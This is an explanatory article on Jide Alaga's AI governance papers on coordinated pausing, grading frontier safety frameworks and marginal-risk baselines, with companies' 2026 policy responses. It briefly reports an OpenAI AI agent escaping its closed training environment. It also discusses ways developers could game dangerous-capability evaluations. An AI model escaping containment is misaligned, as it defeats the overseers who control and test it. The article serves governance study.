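# Jide Alaga on external scrutiny of frontier AI companies' safety commitments

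## Alaga's papers and the case against self-assessment

Jide Alaga is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how institutions should control the development and use of artificial intelligence. His papers, all co-authored, concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The leading developers of these models have each published a policy promising to keep catastrophic risks from them at an acceptable level. Alaga and his co-authors argue that a company should not be the final judge of whether its own policy is good enough or whether it has followed it. They propose ways for outside experts, auditors and governments to judge instead.

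Alaga has a degree in political science from the University of Toronto and was a Research Scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He then joined the policy staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and that, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR* page, was formerly called ARC Evals. METR's undated *Jide Alaga* page still lists him there, but GovAI's more recent *Jide Alaga* page lists him as a Research Scientist on Google DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment team. Google DeepMind has its own safety policy, so he now works for one of the companies whose promises the papers would open to outside judgement.

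Four papers make up the body of work:

- 2023: In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which several developers pause related work when one developer's model fails its tests for dangerous capabilities.
- September 2024: Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out seven criteria on which outsiders can grade a company's policy from A to F.
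- 2025: Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, ask developers to state what they are comparing a new model with when they describe the risk it adds.
- August 2025: McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a standard for what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests.

### Dangerous capability evaluations and safety frameworks

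All four papers take dangerous capability evaluations for granted. These tests check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. The most common form is a benchmark, in which testers give the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. A human uplift study takes more work. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do. People are often assigned to the groups at random. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to behave harmfully.

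A score means little unless the reader knows how the testers got it. If they did a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities, a low score may reflect their effort rather than the model's limits. McCaslin and colleagues also warn about developers who test a model only with its safeguards on, since it may be more dangerous once a user finds a way around them. For these reasons, an evaluation often neither demonstrates a danger nor rules it out. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone build a biological weapon.

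What a company does with such a result depends on its safety framework, the written policy in which it explains how it will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. Alaga and colleagues count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, a line they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They find four usual parts in a framework:

1. Risk identification. The company describes how a model could lead to a catastrophe, usually in terms of a capability that the model might acquire, and sets the point at which the risk would become unacceptable.
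2. Risk assessment. It specifies the evaluations that would detect the capability and the results that would count as having it.
3. Risk mitigation. It lists the safeguards that each level of capability requires. Most frameworks also contain "red lines", results at which the company must pause and work out how to make the system safe before going on.
4. Risk governance. It explains how it will make sure that its own staff follow the policy, for example by monitoring compliance or by informing outsiders of evaluation results.

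*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the same material into three areas by combining identification with assessment. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but they differ on how often to run evaluations and how much buffer to leave below a threshold. Some companies would delete a model that proved too dangerous, while others would only stop developing it.

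Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and the start-up Magic in July 2024. The main push for frameworks came from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, an intergovernmental meeting where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Thirteen companies that had no framework promised to produce one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

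Many signatories published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies by December 2025, with Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia joining the original four. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still published nothing ten months after the Paris summit, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from September 2026, again found twelve developers with a framework. The frameworks themselves have continued to change, and METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 to 3.4. They also matter more now because the European Union and California attach legal duties to them.

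### The argument, premise by premise

Companies write these frameworks, run most of the evaluations and decide what the results mean. The rubric paper contains all four premises of the case against relying on self-assessment alone.

A safety framework depends on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, but no universal standard defines this, and, as Alaga and colleagues point out, each developer sets the level for itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers, who mostly rely on capability thresholds, with risk managers in longer-established fields, who use explicit methods to determine how much risk is tolerable. A capability threshold identifies the ability that triggers a safeguard, but not how much danger may remain once the safeguard is in place. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored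 twelve companies on whether they define their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify, and none reached 25%. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, promised a "holistic" assessment of risk but specified no method.

The premise is largely accurate as a description, but it does not show that the companies have chosen badly. A regulator would also find the choice hard, because a model's total risk is hard to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, notes that marginal risk, the risk a new model adds relative to a stated baseline, is generally easier to measure, which helps to explain why developers use it. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, who have had no say in how much of that risk is acceptable.

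Those people also struggle to find out whether a company keeps its promises. The records that would show this are internal, and the main public evidence is the model report that a developer publishes with a new model. McCaslin and colleagues found that these reports frequently omit basic details of method. For example, OpenAI converted a published benchmark of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic, and it may well have been an improvement. But unless the company documents such changes properly, an outsider cannot tell what the score measures.

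Even the wording of the promises is hard to track. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions, counting a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength of obligation. In the eight cases where the company had published some account of its revision, a reader of that account could not identify 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the right class of commitment counts as disclosure. For example, OpenAI's commitment to keep enabling external research and government access became a discretionary clause in the next version, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

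Two cautions apply to these figures. Language models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu. The old and new texts are also mostly public, so a patient outsider can compare them line by line, as Zhu did, but no outsider, however patient, can find out that way whether a company ran an evaluation properly. The information gap is therefore much harder to close for a company's conduct than for its wording.

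Alaga and colleagues think companies have a reason to exploit this gap. Many AI companies want the public to see them as responsible, and they can encourage that view by overstating how good their frameworks are, a practice the paper calls "safety washing". Few members of the public have the expertise to notice the exaggeration.

The evidence that firms behave this way comes mostly from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, that tobacco companies funded flawed research for decades, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They chose these cases because something had gone wrong in each, so the cases show that such conduct is possible but not how common it is. Volkswagen was also cheating on tests that regulators required, which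 suggests that outside testing fails too if the tested firm can game it.

The evidence about AI companies is milder. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tried several variants of a model on a general benchmark to get a better score, or compared their models with competitors' outdated results. They say similar behaviour could occur in safety testing in the future, but accuse nobody of it. Zhu's data show a suggestive pattern in how companies report changes to their frameworks. Leaving aside newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Zhu declines to infer a motive, since the people who write changelogs may simply be most enthusiastic about the new measures they have introduced.

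The wish to look responsible can also be useful. Alaga and colleagues rely on it elsewhere in the same paper, hoping that public grades will start a "race to the top" as companies compete for the best marks. Whether companies respond with better frameworks or only better publicity depends largely on whether outsiders can tell the difference.

Even a wholly sincere company may have blind spots, and Alaga and colleagues argue that this alone justifies outside review. The science is young, and a company can pick the wrong threats or rely on evaluations that miss a dangerous capability. Its staff often test new models under intense commercial time pressure, which makes errors more likely. Stelling and colleagues found such a blind spot across the industry. The frameworks start from a list of known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and include few measures for finding others.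 Only Meta had committed to scanning for new kinds of risk after releasing a model.

Some dangers are hard to see from inside any single company. Alaga and Chen describe how each new model may look only slightly riskier than those already on the market while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. This can happen without any developer deceiving anyone.

Outsiders have blind spots too, which weakens the blind-spot premise. The rubric paper concedes that few people have the expertise to grade a framework and that experts may share a bias. Reviewers drawn from the same small field as the company's staff could easily make the same mistakes. But they don't share the company's stake in a release date, so they are better placed to question an assumption that everyone inside finds convenient.

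Alaga and colleagues therefore conclude that companies should not "grade their own homework". They argue that governments should ultimately decide whether a framework is adequate, with input from academia and civil society. They still want companies to check themselves, but not to be the final judge. Firms earn credit under the rubric for monitoring their own staff, and the authors list internal audits among the ways to apply it.

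The paper gives much less argument for making a government the final judge. An independent auditor with good access could close the information gap, catch exaggerated claims and notice blind spots. But it has no more mandate than the company to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should bear. The strongest reason for involving governments is therefore that companies now set the acceptable level of risk themselves. That reason concerns legitimacy and does not show that governments would judge well. Alaga and colleagues seem aware of this, and they urge regulators to begin practising on existing frameworks because the skill will take time to build.

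### Three questions about any framework

The rubric groups its criteria under three questions: whether the framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. These questions correspond roughly to the outcomes that companies endorsed in Seoul.

These questions are separate, because a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another. A company may follow every line of a framework whose evaluations test for the wrong thing, or write an excellent framework and skip a test when a launch date gets close. It may also do everything right in private, but then the public has no grounds for trusting it over a competitor that does not. People outside the company can answer the first two questions only to the extent that the answer to the third allows.

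Current frameworks have gaps under each heading. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits five developers with fuller frameworks than before but finds that they have "weak teeth". Some lack quantitative thresholds, which makes it hard to know whether they would work. Some do not make clear who has authority to decide, so nobody in particular has to follow them. Some do not provide for a genuinely independent audit.

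## Coordinated pausing and who decides when developers stop

A red line in a safety framework stops work on a dangerous model only at the company that wrote the framework. A competitor may be training a model of similar size on similar data, and that model may well pose the same danger. In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett therefore proposed that when one developer's model fails an evaluation, other developers should stop related work too.

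Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their largest models for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. The main difference between coordinated pausing and the letter's proposal is that work stops only when a particular model fails its tests, and resumes once the developers have dealt with the cause.

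### The five steps

1. Evaluation. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Individual pause. Each time a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Coordinated pause. The other developers learn of the failure, from the developer itself, from a public announcement or from a third party, and stop work on their own similar models.
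4. Investigation. The developer isolates the model and guards it against theft. It then finds out why the model failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Resumption. Work starts again only when the developers reach a safety threshold.

During a pause, developers stop training the failed model, including fine-tuning it, and stop developing similar models. They do not release any of these models, and they restrict access to similar models already on the market. They can restrict access only if users reach those models through the company's own servers, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to release frontier models openly. Developers also stop publishing related research, so that nobody else can quickly build a model with the same ability. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should stop doing that research altogether.

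Experts seem to support the basic idea. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 of them, in which 98% agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents may have had different thresholds in mind. The statement also doesn't address whether a lab should stop because of a competitor's model, which is the distinctive part of the scheme. The same experts were less supportive of labs inspecting one another, which scored 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, among the lowest ratings in the survey.

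### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the five steps. They differ mainly in who holds the power to make decisions.

| Version | Who evaluates | Who enforces the pause | Who permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
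| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers collectively |
| Mutual auditor | The mutual auditor | The mutual auditor | The mutual auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with one another. A variant would make membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, conditional on a promise to pause. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside body.

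To see how the voluntary and mutual-auditor versions differ, suppose a company called Halden is partway through training a model that turns out to be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A competitor, Corvin, is training a similar model.

Under voluntary pausing, Halden may well have run the test itself, and it decides whether the result counts as a failure. Outsiders expect it to publish a summary before it releases the model or any related research, so they may hear nothing for months. Once the summary is out, Corvin can read it, and other researchers can examine it and call for a pause. Each company then decides how much work to stop and for how long. Corvin will probably want to resume first, since its own model has not failed a test. If Halden keeps the result to itself, the public has to rely on an employee to reveal it. Halden could even supply the model privately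 to a few clients, probably without the public or Corvin finding out.

A mutual auditor runs the test and applies the same danger threshold to both companies. When Halden's model fails, the auditor tells Halden, whose contract requires it to stop. The contract also allows the auditor to notify Corvin, which has promised to pause similar work whenever it gets such a notice, so the two companies never have to speak to each other. The auditor investigates with Halden's help, Halden tries to fix the problem, and the auditor tests the model again. Alaga and Schuett suggest using harder and more varied tests this time, so that the safety threshold is higher than the danger threshold. Neither company resumes until the auditor agrees.

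Halden could still refuse to stop. Courts in many countries rarely force a company to perform a contract, so Halden might carry on and pay the damages. Alaga and Schuett propose tying the penalty to revenue and making it large enough to deter this.

Alaga and Schuett would "strictly prefer" any other version of coordinated pausing to the voluntary one. Public pressure may not outweigh money, prestige or national interest when the stakes are high, and a single developer that stays out might cause severe harm. A company that tests its own models can also, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the results below the danger threshold. But voluntary pausing needs no contract or new law and can adapt quickly to events, so Alaga and Schuett accept it as a stopgap.

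Alaga and Schuett place the mutual auditor close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what might realistically happen. They think it is about as feasible as a pausing agreement but would lead to better decisions, because one body would apply the same tests to every developer, would probably be less biased than the developers, and would have enough access to the models to notice some breaches. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, METR, which was then called ARC Evals.

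Eventually they want the law to require pausing. A regulator can investigate and fine developers, and this is the only version in which a democratically legitimate body takes part in the decision. They expect difficulties because legislation is slow, companies may lobby for weak rules, a government may prefer its regulator to go easy on industry, and terms such as "dangerous capability" are hard to define in a statute.

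### Antitrust law

Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to coordinated pausing. Both the European Union and the United States prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and a joint promise to stop developing products looks a lot like one. They suggest that developers could make their commitments independently, avoid discussing them with each other and let a third party report a failed evaluation. They say they are not antitrust experts, but they imagine that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the problem.

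Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has since examined their versions under American law and is less confident. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A pausing agreement risks being treated the same way. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

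Felstead finds the mutual auditor easier to defend, because each company has a contract only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would hold back another company's products, so a court could treat the set of contracts as a single restraint. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because there is no agreement to prosecute. A statute requiring pauses would largely remove the problem, since companies that pause to comply with the law are not conspiring.

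The "sweet spot" therefore looks riskier than it did in 2023. Notification duties, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence of an agreement. A company's lawyers might advise against signing even if they expected to win in court, because the case could take years and losing would mean triple damages. As a possible solution, Alaga and Schuett mention a narrow exemption modelled on Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which the government used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Felstead would start with guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

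### Other objections

Developers may also refuse to give one auditor so much power. A pause could cost them billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett concede that developers might balk even if they trusted the auditor, found its tests objective and knew that their main competitors had signed up. As an alternative, they suggest several auditors, any of whom could trigger a pause for everyone. This gives developers more choice and may catch more kinds of failure, but the auditors would have to agree on what counts as failing.

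The market may produce several auditors anyway. Auditing is profitable, so new firms would enter, and a developer would have reason to hire the most lenient one that still looked respectable. Auditors might then compete by lowering their standards. If an auditor ordered a pause, its client could also sue it over lost profits. A law could make both problems manageable by licensing auditors and protecting them when they act in good faith, but the scheme would then be close to a legal requirement.

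Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett propose private test questions, partly secret methods and long evaluations in which human testers adapt as they go. A developer could also submit one model for testing and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined, for example, was not the one OpenAI released. An auditor could compare the two models' answers on a secret set of questions, or a cloud provider could check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights.

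The leading developer might fake a failed evaluation to make its competitors pause. It would have to pause too, but it would keep its lead. Alaga and Schuett reply that developers should run evaluations transparently so that other researchers can check them, and that a fake would need the cooperation of several teams, and anyone on those teams might blow the whistle. That transparency is in tension with their answer to developers gaming the tests, which depends on keeping parts of the tests secret. A mutual auditor eases the tension because it can see the parts hidden from developers and the public, but voluntary pausing has no such auditor.

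A pause in the United States might also let Chinese companies catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short to matter much, American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The third reason has held up worst. OpenAI now expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier, and a scheme confined to a few American companies would not cover them.

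A pause could backfire if developers spent it improving their algorithms and then applied all the improvements at once when it ended. Alaga and Schuett say the restrictions must slow both deployment and capabilities research. That is hard to reconcile with their uncertainty about whether to pause related research. Because some safety techniques also make models more capable, Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause.

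The expected benefits of a pause are that it would keep a dangerous model from becoming more dangerous and give safety researchers time to study a real hazard instead of a toy example. The paper acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for these benefits, since nobody had tried the scheme.

### What the scheme leaves undefined

Alaga and Schuett do not say what result should count as failing. They want the danger threshold to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but this conflicts with their aim of catching every model that could cause severe harm. A scheme with a single trigger also needs a rule for inconclusive results, like those that led companies to strengthen their safeguards in 2025. The problem appears to remain unsolved, since Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model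 has crossed a risk threshold.

They also leave open which models count as "similar", listing architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria without setting any limits. One failure could stop most of the industry if the definition is broad, but a narrow definition could let a competitor carry on with a model that has the same dangerous ability. Whoever applies the definition also needs confidential details from both companies, which competitors would be unwise to exchange because of antitrust law. This is a good reason to have a mutual auditor, although the paper does not make this argument.

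### What companies said and did in 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy came out in the same month as the pausing paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

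Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of that kind. It will then delay until it at least matches their overall protection.

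Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is where a coordinated pause would be most useful. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw this as a broken commitment. Anthropic says that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which would mean it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. Still, a company could abandon a voluntary pledge when competition made it look too burdensome, much as Alaga and Schuett had warned. But the pledge covered only Anthropic, and even a binding contract with Anthropic would not have stopped its competitors. The episode therefore supports the case for coordination at least as strongly as the case for enforcement. Anthropic now writes that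 the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

In June Anthropic went further in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. The company says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thinks checking this would be harder than verifying an arms treaty, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It also says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett had discussed all three in 2023, and Anthropic leaves them for later talks. No other company had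 agreed to the idea when The Next Web reported it in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

OpenAI paused on its own in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Voluntary pauses can therefore happen even in a close race, but this one followed an incident, not a failed evaluation. OpenAI now argues that cautious labs need shared rules so that they do not fall behind.

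In OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better.

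A general limit of this kend would avoid the question of which models are similar, because the same limit would apply to every model. It would not show whether a model is dangerous. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Limiting it would push labs to get their gains from the later stage, reinforcement learning, instead.

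Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is also somewhat unclear how binding the limits would be. Kaplan describes an earlier version, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, in which each lab would adopt the common limits individually. On Felstead's reasoning, that is legally safer than an agreement between labs, but it leaves each lab free to change its mind, as Anthropic did in February.

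Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for the nearest thing to an outside adjudicator. The company intends to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI systems. To fill the role of mutual auditor, they would also need contracts with Anthropic's competitors and the authority to order a pause.

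## Grading safety frameworks from outside

A mutual auditor needs contracts with the companies it oversees, but anyone with a copy of a safety framework can start grading it without the developer's permission. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues published a rubric describing what graders should look for. They compare grading to peer review in science because the first frameworks will probably have serious shortcomings that outside readers can help to find.

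### The seven criteria

The rubric groups seven criteria into three categories. Effectiveness covers whether a framework would work, adherence covers whether the company will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can tell if both are true. Each criterion has two to four indicators, for a total of 21.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, how likely is it that risks would stay acceptable? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
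| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty, such as unforeseen threats or safeguards that fail? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How difficult are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep its commitments? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
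| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff who implement the framework have the means and the independence to do so? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework and how the company implements it? | Expert review, implementation audits |

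Suppose a company promises to filter out questions about pathogens once its model passes a certain test score. For the effectiveness indicator "causal pathways", a grader would check that each step leads to the next: the test detects the ability in time, the filter catches the dangerous questions, and users cannot easily get round it. For "empirical evidence", another indicator, the grader would look for experiments that support each step. Alaga and colleagues give less weight to expert opinion, since experts may be biased. They also separate credibility from industry practice. A company could match its best competitor and still deserve a low grade, because the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until somebody can formally verify that it is safe.

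For adherence, the autonomy indicator concerns whether a product team can interfere with the people who run the safety tests. For assurance, comprehensiveness requires the framework to be described fully enough for another organisation to implement it, much as a scientific paper should let others repeat the experiment.

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, leaves only marginal room for improvement and reflects an effort that clearly matches the stakes. An F means that the framework fails the criterion completely and needs work in almost every part. These definitions combine results with effort, and the rubric does not specify which should decide the grade when a company works extremely hard on a problem that nobody has solved.

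### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

A survey is the cheapest way to apply the rubric. Independent experts grade each criterion and can explain their reasons, and the organiser averages the grades. Alaga and colleagues would like more than 20 respondents but doubt that enough qualified people will have the time.

In a Delphi study, the experts fill in the same survey, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons and discuss them in a workshop. They can then change their grades. This exposes them to arguments they had missed, but it takes much more coordination than a survey alone, and they may adopt the most prominent expert's view instead of the best-argued one. It also gives them no more access to the company.

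Auditors do get that access. They sign confidentiality agreements, interview key staff, review financial documents and may visit the company's offices to run or watch safety tests. Audits take the most time and may be the most expensive. Alaga and colleagues expect them to help particularly with credibility and all three adherence criteria: feasibility, compliance and empowerment. An auditor could check whether a safety team has enough people, which a survey respondent can only guess. But an audit depends on the company's cooperation, and the company may also choose the auditor, so auditors may be the least independent graders despite being the best informed.

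### Combining the grades

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. They imagine a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. The company would keep its promises and outsiders could confirm it, but the promises would not protect anyone. Such a framework could plausibly exist, because weak promises are easy to keep, explain and audit.

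The rubric attaches no numbers to the letters. If an A is worth 5 points, an F is worth 0 and the other grades fall evenly between them, the plain average is 25 ÷ 7, or 3.57 out of 5. That is better than a C for a framework that would not work. Readers may do a similar sum in their heads even if the graders don't, so Alaga and colleagues suggest that an explicit formula might be needed after all. They offer one possibility in a footnote:

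(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

If each category's score is the average of its criteria and all the weights are 1, the imagined framework scores 0 × 5 × 5 = 0. This result is more sensible, but the formula's weights have no effect on rankings because they multiply into one constant that is the same for every framework.

If a framework's overall grade is the product of its scores, raising a score to a power can change how frameworks rank, but multiplying it by a weight can't. Suppose one framework scores 2 for effectiveness, 5 for adherence and 4 for assurance, while another scores 3, 4 and 3. Their products are 40 and 36. The first ranks higher whatever the weights, because each weight multiplies both products equally. Squaring the effectiveness scores changes the products to 80 and 108, so the second ranks higher.

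Even the product of the scores can overrate a framework. A framework with an F for credibility and an A for everything else would average 2.5 for effectiveness and get 62.5 out of a possible 125, the same as one with almost a B in every category. Requiring a minimum grade for credibility would probably solve this more simply than any formula.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Clarity is one of the indicators, and many frameworks leave a central term, marginal risk, unclear. Developers often base decisions about a model on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to a baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen found that developers' frameworks specify this baseline inconsistently. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the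 most dangerous models already available.

Amazon's 2025 framework compares a model with "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues note in GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the existing tools might include other companies' models, but Amazon does not say whether they do.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the reported increase in risk. Suppose developers release five models in sequence, and each adds 10% to the risk left by the last. With a post-AI baseline, every developer reports an increase of 10%. With a pre-AI baseline, the developer of the fifth model reports an increase of 61%, because 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. All of these figures are accurate, but only the 61% includes the risk added by the earlier models.

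Percentages can also mislead when the starting risk is unknown. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. They want developers to state the increase in absolute terms. They also ask whether a company's baseline should include its own earlier models. If it does, the company can raise the risk with one release and then measure the next one against that higher level.

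Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warns that a group of models could together exceed a catastrophic risk threshold even if each stays below it alone. For example, an attacker might combine several models that testers had found safe individually.

There is a reasonable case for a post-AI baseline, since strict safeguards on a new model achieve little if anyone can get the same help from an old one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that a fixed historical standard could handicap a developer whose competitors are less careful. It concedes that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep" and leaves the question open. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers were still using different baselines in April 2026, including human performance.

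Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The first recommendation would take very little effort, and a developer could report both figures. The third is much harder because no single company controls the combined risk.

### Clauses about competitors

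Some companies have written frameworks that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add only a small amount of risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions for such a change. It would have to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly,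 and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Meta's 2025 framework made the comparison part of its risk threshold. A model counted as a critical risk only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, the rule could leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because the catastrophe could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule.

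To use such a clause responsibly, a company must know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Both are hard to establish. Anthropic had full access to Claude Opus 4 but was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold when it released it with stronger protections. Competitors may also keep some of their safeguards secret.

The company must also show that weakening its safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged, which is doubtful for several kinds of harm:

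- Misuse: A terrorist may not know that a less protected model exists, or may find it harder to use. Two models with different strengths could also be more useful together than either would be alone.
- Accidents: Harm to users' mental health probably grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models.
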